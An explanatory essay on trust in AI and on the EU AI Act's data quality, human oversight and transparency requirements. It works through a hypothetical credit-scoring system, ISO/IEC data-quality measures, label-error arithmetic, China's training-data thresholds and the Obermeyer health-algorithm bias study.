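# Data Quality, Human Oversight and Transparency Requirements as Ways to Build Trust in AI

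## Trust, trustworthiness and the three requirements

Organisations increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a place on a course. Governments and standards bodies have responded with rules on how companies should build these systems and how their customers should use them. Three requirements recur in those rules: data quality, human oversight and transparency. The data behind a system should suit its purpose, people should be able to monitor the system and correct or stop it, and those who run it, audit it or live with its results should get information they can use. The most detailed legal version of these requirements is in the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act, whose opening paragraphs include "the need to build trust" among the reasons for regulating.

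A hypothetical bank handles 10,000 loan applications a year, or about 40 each working day. A software company has sold it a system that reads every application and recommends whether to approve it. A loan officer sees the recommendation and makes the decision. The software company is the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market. The bank is the deployer, which uses the system in its own work. The officer is the overseer, and the applicant is the affected person. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has an *AI Act* page that lists credit scoring as a "high-risk" use when it can lead to someone being refused a loan. High-risk uses are subject to the Act's strictest product requirements.

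### What trust means

Much of the field still relies on a definition from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that the other party will do something important to the person trusting, whether or not that person can monitor or control them. This definition distinguishes trust from cooperation and predictability. An employee may willingly cooperate with a colleague she distrusts because she knows a powerful manager would punish him for harming her. Staff may find a boss predictable because he always punishes the bearer of bad news, so they will not risk bringing him any.

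The part about monitoring matters for AI because human oversight is a form of monitoring. An officer who redid every credit assessment would hardly need to trust the system. The philosopher Onora O'Neill made the general point in the BBC's Reith Lectures: "Where we have guarantees or proofs, we don't need to trust." But O'Neill (2002) went on to argue in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* that guarantees are always incomplete, and that every system of checks rests at some point on trust in the people who do the checking. With 40 files a day, the officer can examine some recommendations closely but has to accept others largely unchecked.

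Mayer and colleagues wrote about trust in a party with a will of its own, which a credit model lacks. For AI, it is enough to define trust as a person's willingness to rely on a system or institution that could fail them. A system or institution is trustworthy if it deserves that reliance, whatever people believe about it.

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people work with automatic systems, also distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. A person's beliefs about a machine shape their trust in it, that trust shapes what they intend to do, and circumstances then help determine what they do. An operator may trust a device but leave it off because there is no time to engage it. Presumably, people may also rely on a system without trusting it, as when a tired loan officer follows a recommendation she doubts. A log showing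 that officers agreed with the system 97 percent of the time would therefore be a record of reliance and only weak evidence about trust.

Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with a system's actual trustworthiness. Lee and See described two ways trust can be miscalibrated. Overtrust leads to misuse, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust leads to disuse. Operators in paper mills, for example, rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

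Trust can match a system's average accuracy and still be badly calibrated for particular groups. Suppose the bank's system gives the right recommendation in 9,000 of the 10,000 cases, and the officer trusts it to that degree. If the system is right for 95 percent of the 8,000 applicants with salaried jobs (400 errors) and 70 percent of the 2,000 who are self-employed (600 errors), the officer trusts it slightly too little for the salaried applicants and far too much for the self-employed. Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, used a similar credit-scoring case to argue that "trusting a model to be correct" means knowing the patterns that separate its correct answers from its wrong ones.

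They also asked what causes the trust. They consider trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that making the system better or worse would change how much people trust it. In their example, a user trusts a system because its interface is polished. That user is often right, because well-funded projects tend to have both good interfaces and good models, but would go on trusting the system if someone quietly degraded the model. Trust can therefore be appropriate without being warranted, as *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) points out. The difference is easy to overlook while the system performs well, and it starts to matter after an update or a change in the economy.

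Jacovi and colleagues add that trust always concerns a particular promise, which they call a contract. An applicant might trust the bank to keep her data private but doubt that it will score her fairly. Asking whether she "trusts AI" would not distinguish between the two.

### Who trusts whom

Mayer and colleagues complained that researchers often failed to say who was trusting whom, and then switched between different relationships without noticing. AI policy makes the same mistake easy, since it usually treats "trust in AI" as a single quantity. In the bank, there are at least three trust relationships.

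The loan officer trusts the system and risks a bad loan, but because she sees its recommendations every day, she can learn something from experience about when to doubt them. The bank trusts the provider. It probably cannot inspect the provider's training data, so it depends on documents, test results and the terms of sale. Some of this may not be trust in Mayer's sense, since a bank that can sue over a defective product is partly relying on the courts.

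The applicant trusts the bank, or has to deal with it anyway. She may never see the system or know that it exists. Jacovi and colleagues describe her risk as being refused a loan she deserves, or being charged a higher interest rate on it, and they speak of her trust only if she has a choice about the use of the model. O'Neill was wary of inferring trust from behaviour where people have no alternative. If every lender in town uses similar software, people's continuing to apply is very weak evidence of what they think of it.

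The same system can also deserve one person's trust but not another's. A lending system that avoids defaults by rejecting many people who would have repaid might fully deserve the loan officer's trust if she only wants it to prevent bad loans, but it would not deserve the applicant's trust.

### The three requirements

Data quality is how well a data set suits its intended purpose, judged by characteristics such as correctness, completeness, relevance and representativeness. Representativeness is how well the data reflect the people and conditions the system will encounter in use. For example, if few of the past loans used to train a credit model went to self-employed people, the model has little data about them. The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which set out options for a future law, gave the example of a system that works less well for women because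 it was trained mainly on data from men. It proposed that training data for high-risk uses be broad enough to cover all relevant scenarios and representative enough to avoid unlawful discrimination. Article 10 of the AI Act now sets the legal requirement for data quality.

Human oversight covers the arrangements that let people understand, monitor, correct or stop an AI system in use. *Article 14* of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are running, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Most of the difficulty lies in making oversight effective. At the bank, oversight includes the officer's power to override the system's output and whatever helps her judge when to do so. According to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC),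 the measures may include technical aids for understanding a decision, screen design and staff training, and providers should test whether the measures they choose reduce risk.

Transparency means giving overseers, auditors or the public information about a system that they can use. For high-risk systems, Article 13 of the Act mainly covers information that providers give to deployers: what the system can do, how well it performs, what its limits are and which circumstances could make it dangerous. The JRC ties this to oversight, because a deployer needs the information to supervise the system and take corrective action. The bank's officer would want to know about the 70 percent figure. An applicant might instead need to know that software played a part in her refusal and what counted against her, while an auditor might ask for test records.

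### From voluntary guidelines to binding law

These requirements come in three forms. A law binds those it covers, and authorities can enforce it. A technical standard is a detailed specification that experts agree on in a standards body, and following it is normally voluntary. A voluntary framework is looser still, and may be a set of principles, a checklist or a pledge that an organisation adopts.

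The EU's AI Act states what a high-risk system must achieve, and harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, describe how to achieve it. Once the Commission has cited such a standard in the Official Journal, a provider that follows it receives a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume that the product meets the requirements the standard covers. A standard has less force without a law behind it. In *Enhancing Trust Through Standards*, Sankaran (2025) compared international AI standards with regulation in the EU, Colorado and China, and judged that enforcement was the weak point of voluntary standards in places such as Colorado.

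The requirements began as a voluntary framework. In April 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the Commission, published *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) after receiving more than 500 comments on a first draft. The guidelines listed seven requirements, starting with human agency and oversight. Data governance was grouped with privacy, and transparency was a separate requirement. The guidelines also included an assessment list that companies could use to check themselves, which over 350 organisations tested in the second half of 2019.

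That trial helped make the case for a law. The European Commission reported in February 2020 that existing legislation already reflected a number of the seven requirements, but that in many sectors nothing specifically covered transparency, traceability or human oversight. Its White Paper proposed to fill the gap and create what it called an "ecosystem of trust". The Commission argued, partly on economic grounds, that clear rules would build trust and so speed up adoption of AI. It called lack of trust a main factor holding back wider use, but gave no figure for this. The White Paper also moved quickly from trust to trustworthiness. It said that people should be able to trust digital technology, and in the next sentence called trustworthiness a prerequisite for its uptake. The second claim is doubtful as a description of behaviour, because people often take up untrustworthy products, but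 it makes more sense as a statement of what ought to come first.

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act opens with recitals, numbered paragraphs that give the reasons for the law. The first includes the aim of promoting the uptake of "human centric and trustworthy" AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, and the seventh refers to the 2019 guidelines. An amending regulation (European Union, 2026) repeats this aim, but the high-risk rules for uses such as credit scoring will now apply only from 2 December 2027.

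### How a rule is supposed to produce trust

The White Paper went from rules to trust in a single step. Spelled out, the route has four links:

1. The rule changes what providers and deployers do.
2. The new practice makes the system more reliable.
3. Credible evidence of this reaches the people concerned.
4. Those people adjust how far they rely on the system or the institution.

Any of these can fail while the others hold.

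At the first link, a rule may change little besides the paperwork. O'Neill described how targets in British public services gave schools a reason to choose easier exams and hospitals a reason to favour the procedures that cut waiting lists fastest. A bank that has to show human review of its loan decisions can count the reviews, but the count will rise whether or not anyone reads the files. A rule may also change practice but address the wrong risk. The JRC observes that existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, whereas the Act addresses harm to individuals. A bank could manage its own losses carefully without making its applicants any better off.

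Sometimes practice does change but the system stays as unreliable as before. The provider might correct every wrong entry in its loan records, but the records might still cover too few self-employed borrowers. The bank might give its officer the power to override the system but no information that the system lacks. Her corrections could well then introduce as many errors as they remove.

The third link depends on the quality of the test as well as the system. Jacovi and colleagues call trust based on a system's observed behaviour "extrinsic", and argue that it amounts to trust in the evaluation. The evaluation deserves that trust only if the test data represent real cases, conditions do not shift much afterwards, and the measure captures the promise in question. If the promise was to treat self-employed applicants as well as everyone else, an overall accuracy of 90 percent does not show whether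 it was met.

The evidence must then reach people in a form they can check. O'Neill noticed that reports of mistrust had grown while institutions were publishing more about themselves. This is a correlation, and it relies on opinion polls, which she viewed with suspicion. Her explanation is more persuasive than the trend. She argued that people place trust well when they can trace a specific claim to a source and make some check on its reliability, and that large amounts of unsorted information do not help them do this. An auditor's certificate is also not enough for someone who cannot judge the auditor.

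At the last link, people may have good evidence and not act on it, because the officer has 40 files to clear or the applicant has no other lender. Trust also has to adjust in both directions. If the provider discloses the 70 percent figure and the officer then relies less on the system for self-employed applicants, her trust has fallen and the transparency requirement has worked. A survey that counted only rising trust as success would record this as a failure.

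A polished interface or an official-looking label can also raise trust with none of the first three links in place. To detect this, Jacovi and colleagues propose measuring how much people trust the system, changing its real quality, and measuring their trust again. The bank could run a trial on old applications, so that nobody would lose a loan, and give some officers a deliberately weakened version of the system. If those officers came to trust it as much as their colleagues trusted the original, their trust could not be based on its quality.

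## How data quality is specified and measured

The bank's system for judging loan applications learned from records of earlier loans, so errors and gaps in those records can carry over into its recommendations. Article 10 of the AI Act covers three kinds of data. Training data are the examples a model learns from. Validation data help developers compare versions and adjust settings. Developers keep testing data separate and use them to estimate how well the finished system will work on new cases.

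The European Commission's *Article 10* page gives the text as of 27 July 2026, after that year's amendments. The quality criteria in paragraphs 2 to 4 apply to training, validation and testing data. For high-risk systems that do not learn from data, such as a scorecard whose rules credit experts wrote by hand, paragraph 6 applies the criteria only to the testing data. The conditions for using sensitive personal data to check for bias have moved from paragraph 5 to a separate article.

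### What Article 10 requires

Paragraph 2 requires data governance and management practices that suit the system's intended purpose, and lists what they must cover. The right-hand column below gives examples of what the loan system's provider might write down.

| What paragraph 2 covers | What the provider might write down |
|---|---|
| (a) Design choices | Why the model predicts default within two years and not over the whole life of a loan |
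| (b) Collection and origin | Which lenders supplied the records, from which years, and why they first collected the personal data |
| (c) Preparation, such as labelling and cleaning | How staff marked loans as repaid or defaulted, removed duplicates and filled in missing incomes |
| (d) Assumptions about what the data measure and represent | That a payment 90 days late means the borrower could not afford the loan |
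| (e) Availability, quantity and suitability | 60,000 loans, including 1,200 to people who had recently moved to the country |
| (f) Possible biases | Whether default labels are less reliable for some groups |
| (g) Measures against those biases | A second check of the labels for those groups |
| (h) Gaps that prevent compliance, and how to address them | Too few recent arrivals to test the system on, and a plan to get records from other lenders |

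Paragraph 2 does not prescribe a form for any of this, but a provider could hardly show that it had examined its assumptions without writing them down. The assumption about late payments shows why the law requires providers to state them. It would also count a borrower who withheld a payment in a dispute with the bank, so the records could be accurate about who was 90 days late and still be a poor guide to who can afford a loan.

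On bias, the paragraph specifically mentions systems whose outputs influence their later inputs. The loan system is one of these because the bank only learns whether people repay if it lends to them, so this year's refusals affect which records are available for training next year.

Paragraph 3 requires that, given the system's purpose, the data be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and gaps. They must also have appropriate statistical properties, including for the groups of people on whom the provider intends the system to be used.

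The Article gives no figure for "sufficiently", and what is sufficient depends on the purpose. The reference to groups suggests that a data set could match the population as a whole and still not meet the criteria. The provider can meet them with one data set or several combined, which is useful when a group is small.

"To the best extent possible" applies to errors and completeness. The provider does not have to prove that 60,000 loan records contain no mistakes, but it would have more trouble defending errors it knew about and could have corrected. The Article leaves open whether cost counts in deciding what is possible. A summary on the Commission's page drops both qualifiers and calls for data that are "relevant, representative, and free of errors", but it is not legally binding.

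Paragraph 4 adds that the data must take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system will operate, as far as the intended purpose requires. A model trained on loans in large cities might do badly in a farming region where incomes arrive once a year, and one trained on mortgages might do badly on car loans.

### From legal terms to measures

A provider still has to decide how to check data quality, and can use ISO/IEC 5259, a five-part series of voluntary standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Part 1 defines the terms, Part 2 contains measures, Part 3 sets requirements for managing data quality, Part 4 describes a process, and Part 5 is for the boards and other governing bodies that oversee the work.

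The final draft of Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), defines a characteristic as a category of data quality, such as accuracy or completeness. A measure assigns a number to a characteristic, and a requirement adds acceptance criteria, which can be numbers or descriptions and depend on how the organisation will use the data. Part 2 has 23 characteristics, including relevance and representativeness. The organisation chooses which characteristics and measures to use and sets its own criteria, so following the standard does not commit the provider to any particular level of quality.

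Most of the measures are simple fractions. Jung, Restat and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics*, write them as A/B, where B is the number of items to which a requirement applies and A is the number that meet it. Completeness is the easiest case:

completeness = values present ÷ values expected

*The Effects of Data Quality on Machine Learning Performance on Tabular Data* (2022) gives the example of a table with 12 values, two of them missing. Its completeness is 10/12, or about 83 percent.

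Even completeness can be misleading. If income is present for every salaried borrower and for 95 percent of the self-employed, who make up a fifth of the records, the income field is 99 percent complete, but all the missing values belong to the self-employed. The result also depends on what the provider counts. ISO/IEC 5259 has separate measures for values, whole records and labels. In a hospital data set that Jung and colleagues used for testing, 98.7 percent of the values were present, but only 83.3 percent of the records had no gaps. And if a clerk typed −999 for an unknown income, software that looks only for empty fields will count it as a value.

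Accuracy is harder to measure, because the data alone do not show whether an entry is true. The ISO standards distinguish syntactic accuracy (whether an entry has a valid form) from semantic accuracy (whether it is correct). In the employment field, "Slaried" is syntactically inaccurate, while "Salaried" is syntactically accurate but semantically inaccurate if the borrower is self-employed. Jung and colleagues point out that the standards define syntactic accuracy as the share of values that are syntactically accurate, but do not explain how to decide whether a particular value meets that description.

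They wrote software for 20 of the measures and tested it by adding errors to the hospital data. Their measure of syntactic accuracy learned the permitted values from clean records. Its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.49 when they put typing errors into half the values in the affected columns, but by only 0.004 when they swapped half the values for others from the same column, because every swapped value was a permitted one. A semantic measure that used a large language model to judge each value in the context of its record did much better, falling by 0.57. A provider that ran only the syntactic check would probably miss swaps, such as a self-employed borrower recorded as salaried.

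One of the scores rose as the data got worse. It was based on the share of values that appear only once in a column. This is a sensible test for customer numbers, where duplicates suggest a mistake, but in columns of ordinary categories, typing errors create new one-off values, which raises the score. A provider that reported a single average of all its measures could easily hide this problem.

Jung and colleagues also sorted the measures by what a person has to supply before software can compute them, and this differs across the criteria in Article 10(3). Most completeness measures need only the data. Measures of accuracy and relevance generally need a clean reference set or limits set by an expert. They list one measure of representativeness and conclude that software cannot compute it without expert judgement. The standard therefore gives the least help with representativeness, the criterion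 that matters most to the self-employed applicant.

ETSI, a European standards body mainly for telecommunications, has published its own list of 18 measures in a technical report. Help Net Security's *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* (2026) describes how researchers tried them on a US census data set. About 31 percent of the men in it were high earners, compared with about 11 percent of the women, and the report treats a gap of this size as a warning sign of bias. But the census could have recorded incomes correctly, and a model trained on them might still be unfair to women. Changing the entries would then make the data less accurate, so the provider has to decide whether the gap is a mistake, a real difference that should not influence the model's decisions, or a real difference that should.

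### How many cases a small group needs

Some of the judgement about representativeness can still be arithmetic. Suppose the provider draws 5,000 test cases at random from past applications, and 2 percent of applicants are recent arrivals in the country. The test set will contain about 100 of them. If the system gets 10 of these cases wrong, the measured error rate is 10 percent, but another random sample of 100 would probably give a somewhat different figure. The usual approximation for the 95 percent margin of error is:

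margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the measured error rate and n is the number of cases. With p at 0.10 and n at 100, the margin is about 5.9 percentage points, so the true error rate for recent arrivals could plausibly be from 4 to 16 percent. For women who are recent arrivals, perhaps 50 cases, the margin would be over 8 points.

The overall error rate does not reveal this. An error rate of 10 percent across all 5,000 cases has a margin of error of only 0.8 percentage points. If the system's error rate for recent arrivals doubled from 10 to 20 percent, the overall rate would rise by 0.2 points, too little for anyone to notice. A test set can match the bank's applicants exactly and still leave the provider with little idea of how accurate the system is for some of them.

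With 1,000 cases from the group, the margin falls to about 1.9 points. Getting them by proportional sampling would take 50,000 test cases. Sampling the group separately and adding those cases to the main test set takes far fewer, and the Article's wording about combinations of data sets seems to allow this. The provider must then weight the results when it reports overall performance. If it tests 1,000 recent arrivals and 4,900 other applicants and finds error rates of 20 and 10 percent, pooling the cases gives an overall rate of 11.7 percent. Giving recent arrivals their real share of 2 percent gives 10.2 percent, which is closer to what the bank should expect.

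But the provider has only 1,200 records for this group. Putting 1,000 in the test set would leave 200 for training, and the model might do worse for the people the test was meant to protect. A test set of 400 would have a margin of 2.9 points and leave 800 for training. Neither Article 10 nor the formula determines which split is better. The bank receives only about 200 applications a year from recent arrivals, so getting more records would take a long time unless other lenders could provide them.

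The margin also covers only chance variation in which cases were sampled. If all 1,000 cases came from one city, or from years when jobs were plentiful, the formula would still give 1.9 points, but the result might not apply to the bank's applicants next year.

### Checking the labels

In a test, developers compare the system's answer with a label that is supposed to be the right answer. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 67* page has the recital that explains Article 10's criteria, and it applies them to labels as well. The basic measure is the label error rate:

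label error rate = wrong labels found ÷ labels checked

The provider might compare 400 "repaid" or "defaulted" labels with the original payment records and find 20 wrong. The estimated label error rate is then 5 percent, with a margin of error of about 2.1 percentage points. The comparison can measure label error only because the payment records are more reliable than the labels.

Often there is nothing better to check against. Some borrowers, for instance, repay only after the bank has changed the terms of the loan, and analysts may reasonably disagree about whether to call such a loan good or bad. The provider can have two analysts label the same loans separately and see how often they agree. Simple agreement can be misleading, though, because two people who both call nearly everything good will agree most of the time whatever the files contain. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob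 Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two analysts label 1,000 loans and each calls 100 of them bad. Both call the same 55 loans bad and the same 855 good, so they agree on 91 percent. If they had assigned labels at random in the same proportions, they would have agreed on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 percent. Kappa is therefore (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), which is 0.5. The analysts agreed on only 55 of the 145 loans that at least one of them called bad. If each analyst had called half the loans bad, the same 91 percent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.82.

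Labels can be wrong even when kappa is high. If the bank trained both analysts to count every loan with changed terms as good, they would agree on those loans every time and repeat any mistake in the rule. A low kappa can reveal that the instructions are unclear, but whether they are sensible depends on the assumptions covered by Article 10(2)(d).

### What wrong labels do to a test result

Wrong labels in the test data also distort the measured accuracy of the system. Let a be the system's true accuracy and r the label error rate. Assume that there are only two possible labels, and that label errors are independent of the system's errors. The system then gets credit in two situations: when it is right and the label is right, and when it is wrong and the label is wrong in the same way. This gives:

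measured accuracy = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)r

If a system is right 95 percent of the time and 5 percent of the test labels are wrong, its measured accuracy is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 90.5 percent. Half of its apparent errors are mistakes in the labels. A perfect system would score 95 percent on the same labels.

If the provider knows the label error rate r, it can calculate the true accuracy by subtracting r from the measured accuracy and dividing by 1 − 2r. In practice it has only an estimate of r. If it checks 400 labels and finds 20 wrong, the label error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.9 to 7.1 percent, and a measured accuracy of 90.5 percent would correspond to a true accuracy of between about 93 and 97 percent. Checking more labels would narrow the range.

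Label errors can also make a system appear less accurate for one group when it is equally accurate for all. For example, a system might be right 95 percent of the time for everyone, while 15 percent of the labels for recent arrivals are wrong, perhaps because lenders lost track of people who moved. Measured accuracy for that group would be 81.5 percent, 9 points below the figure for applicants with 5 percent label errors. Changing the model would not address the cause of this gap, which is the labels.

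The assumption of independence is the weak point. If the same mistaken rule produced the labels for both training and testing, the model may have learned the mistake, and the test will count that mistake as correct. In the extreme case, a model that reproduced every label would score 100 percent on the test while being wrong about 5 percent of the loans. Random label errors usually make a good system look worse than it is, but shared errors can make it look better. Shared errors seem more worrying, because a provider has much less reason to investigate an excellent score than a disappointing one.

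### A process from planning to retirement

The calculations are most useful before the provider collects the data, while it can still change the plan. Part 4 of the series, published in Europe as ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), sets out a process that runs from data requirements through planning, acquisition, preparation and provisioning to decommissioning. During this process, the organisation plans for quality, evaluates and improves the data, and checks that the process is working.

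For the loan system, the provider might start by requiring a margin of no more than 3 points on its error estimates for recent arrivals. In planning, it would find that it needs about 400 test cases from this group. It would then acquire records, prepare and label them, and measure completeness and label error. If the labels were poor, it would correct them and measure again before handing the data to the developers. Decommissioning comes at the end of a data set's life. The provider might withdraw a set of old loans after learning that one lender had recorded defaults incorrectly, and would then need to know which versions of the model had used them.

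The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting a separate standard, prEN 18284 (*Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*), that is closer to the wording of the Act. Its scope includes requirements for creating and managing data sets, and methods for assessing their representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, which are close to the four criteria in Article 10(3).

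James Davenport, who leads the working group, outlined a June 2025 version in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (2025). That version started with governance and planning, then separately covered raw data and annotations, the labels and notes that people or software add to the data. Later parts covered a data set's release, maintenance, retirement and use in AI.

Treating annotations separately makes sense because a bank can have good payment records but bad labels, or the reverse. Both parts referred to other standards for bias and poisoned data (data that someone has deliberately corrupted).

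The section on use emphasised the "semantic independence" of testing data. This presumably means that test cases should differ in substance from training cases, not merely be separate entries in a file. If a borrower has three nearly identical loans, two in the training data and one in the test data, the system may do well on the third simply because it has learned from the other two. Keeping all of a borrower's loans in the same set would prevent this, which random splitting does not ensure.

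Much of the work was unfinished at that point. Davenport asked for more contributions on governance and the life cycle of data sets. He also outlined a companion standard on bias and invited help with measuring bias.

### What Europe adopted from ISO

The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reported that China's State Administration for Market Regulation announced at a press conference on 24 November 2026 that the EU had adopted Part 4 of ISO/IEC 5259, a data quality standard developed under Chinese leadership. According to the report, the standard would be an important technical basis for assessing conformity with European requirements.

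CEN did adopt the ISO/IEC text, approving it unchanged on 18 May 2025, but the adoption was not new and has less legal effect than the announcement implies. CEN is an association of standards bodies from 34 countries, including the EU's members, the United Kingdom and Türkiye. Those bodies had until November 2025 to make the text a national standard and withdraw any conflicting ones. Companies are not required to follow the standard.

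Adoption by CEN does not by itself make the text a harmonised standard under the AI Act. The Estonian standards catalogue lists no directive or regulation for the adopted ISO/IEC text, whereas the record for CEN/CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, a draft standard on quality management, names the AI Act. So it seems that following Part 4 can help a provider organise its work and give an auditor something to examine, but does not bring a presumption of conformity with Article 10.

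### China's numerical thresholds

The State Administration for Market Regulation, which made the announcement, also co-issued a Chinese standard that takes a very different approach from Article 10. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, came into effect on 1 November 2025 and applies to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public. It is formally a recommended standard, but it supports the registration and assessment of these services, so companies probably have good reason to follow it.

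Under the standard, a company must check a random sample from each source, such as a website or an open data set, before collecting data from it. If more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the company must not collect from that source. It must check again after collection and must not train on any source that exceeds the limit. "Illegal and unhealthy" content covers 29 types of risk, including incitement to subvert state power, discrimination, infringement of intellectual property and violations of privacy.

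The company must then filter all the training data. An appendix for assessors recommends manually checking at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96 percent of them should be acceptable. It also recommends running software checks on at least 10 percent of the data, and at least 98 percent of that sample should pass.

These figures are easy to apply, but they are less exact than they look. A sample of 4,000 with a 96 percent pass rate has a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points, but the 5 percent rule for sources has no minimum sample size. A company could check 20 pages from a website, find one bad page and stay within the limit. A site where 10 percent of the pages were bad would have about a 39 percent chance of passing that check. Percentages can also hide large numbers, since a collection of a billion items could meet the 96 percent mark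 with 40 million unacceptable ones.

Another difference is that the thresholds limit how much prohibited content goes into a model, whereas Article 10's criteria concern whether the data suit a purpose. The loan records contain hardly any text to object to, so they could easily pass the Chinese check and still include too few recent arrivals. The Chinese standard sets no percentage for ordinary correctness either. For labels that teach a model to do a task, people must check a sample from every batch, and the company must relabel the batch if the sample contains inaccurate content. For labels that teach a model to give safer answers, at least one reviewer must approve every item.

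A single numerical limit would be hard to write for the systems that Article 10 covers. Missing 2 percent of values might be harmless in a field that barely affects a loan recommendation, but serious if all the gaps were in the incomes of self-employed applicants. Without a set limit, however, the provider chooses its own acceptance criteria and has an interest in choosing ones it can meet. An assessor in China can count the bad items in a sample of 4,000, but someone reviewing the loan system has to decide whether a margin of 5.9 points is good enough for recent arrivals and, if it isn't, explain why to a provider that thinks it is.

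## What data quality checks leave out

Most measures of data quality compare a data set with something else, such as payment records, a list of permitted values or the population of applicants. A set of loan records could do well on all these measures and still produce a system that is unfair or that stops working properly a year after the bank buys it.

### A label that measures the wrong thing

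The best-known case comes from American health care. Many health systems run programmes that give extra care to patients with complex needs. Places are limited, so they use commercial software to help decide who gets one. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product with data on nearly 50,000 patients of a large teaching hospital.

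The software read a year of insurance claims and gave each patient a risk score. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. Those above the 55th went to their own doctor, who considered whether it would help them. The researchers found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The trade news site Healthcare Dive reported that, among those who qualified automatically, Black patients had 26.3 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients.

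The problem was the label the developers had trained the software to predict, which was how much each patient's care would cost. They used cost as a proxy for how much care the patient needed, which is harder to observe. But Black patients had less access to care, and the health system spent an average of $1,801 a year less on them, which made them look healthier than they were.

Ordinary checks would have found nothing wrong. The cost figures could have matched the invoices exactly, and the software predicted costs accurately for both Black and white patients, according to Obermeyer's slides in SCAN Health Plan's *Dissecting algorithmic bias*. The bias appeared only when the researchers compared the scores with a separate measure of health. They calculated that removing it would raise Black patients' share of those getting extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

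The researchers then retrained the algorithm, and PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow-up care in hospitals is racially biased* reported an 84 percent reduction in bias. According to the research foundation NIHCM, bias was measured by how many more chronic conditions Black patients had than white patients with the same score. They also offered other organisations free help with their algorithms.

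A later study, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, used health care claims to test a method for choosing among possible labels. With only 1,024 patients, 3 percent of the available data, the method could identify the least biased of three labels: total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions. But someone had to propose the labels first, and the data had to include race.

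In *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026) argue that a model can be accurate and pass formal fairness tests while predicting the wrong thing. One of their examples is a label that shows who went untested rather than who was free of disease. The assumption behind the loan system's 90-day label could fail in a similar way, and writing it down does not test it. To test it, the provider would have to find out why a sample of late payers were late.

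### Accurate records of unequal treatment

A better label does not help if the outcome itself reflects past discrimination. Suppose lenders spent decades refusing mortgages in certain districts. Families there would now have less property and savings, so they might in fact default more often when someone loses a job. A model trained on the loan records would learn to refuse the same families again, even if every entry were accurate.

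Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2022) discuss two versions of this problem. In one, a test underestimates some people. Their example is the SAT, an American college admissions test, which understates the potential of students who could not afford much preparation. Better measurement would help those students.

The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a society that opens its warrior class to everyone. The children of warriors still win nearly all the places because their training has made them the best candidates, so even a perfectly accurate test would preserve their advantage. The winners also receive more training, which widens the gap before the next contest.

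The bank's case could be either, and good data can help determine which by showing whether the difference in default rates is real. If it is, no accuracy measure will reveal a problem, and the bank still has to decide how much the difference should count against an applicant.

### Conditions that change after release

Developers use the word drift for changes that make a model's training data a poorer guide to current cases. The simplest kind is a change in who applies. If the self-employed, for whom the loan system is less accurate, rise from 20 to 40 percent of applicants, the system's overall accuracy falls from 90 to 85 percent, even though its accuracy for each group is unchanged.

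The link between the inputs and the outcome can also change. After interest rates rise, borrowers may default at incomes that used to be safe. The bank would be slow to notice, because the model predicts default within two years and the bank would have to wait that long for complete labels on loans made after the rise.

The meaning of an entry can change while the entry itself stays the same. Adebamowo and colleagues describe diagnosis codes whose meaning varies between hospitals and over time. In the loan records, "self-employed" might once have meant mostly shopkeepers and now include many delivery drivers who find work through an app. A check for permitted values would not detect this change.

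The Act deals with part of this outside Article 10. *It's complicated. The relationship of algorithmic fairness and non-discrimination provisions* (2025) discusses Article 15(4), which covers feedback loops in systems that continue to learn after release. That rule does not obviously cover a model that the provider freezes at release, though its applicants and the economy will still change.

### Models trained on data the provider never saw

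In the cases discussed so far, the provider has at least had the training records. But many companies now build products on a general-purpose model that another company trained for a wide range of tasks, often on text from a large part of the web.

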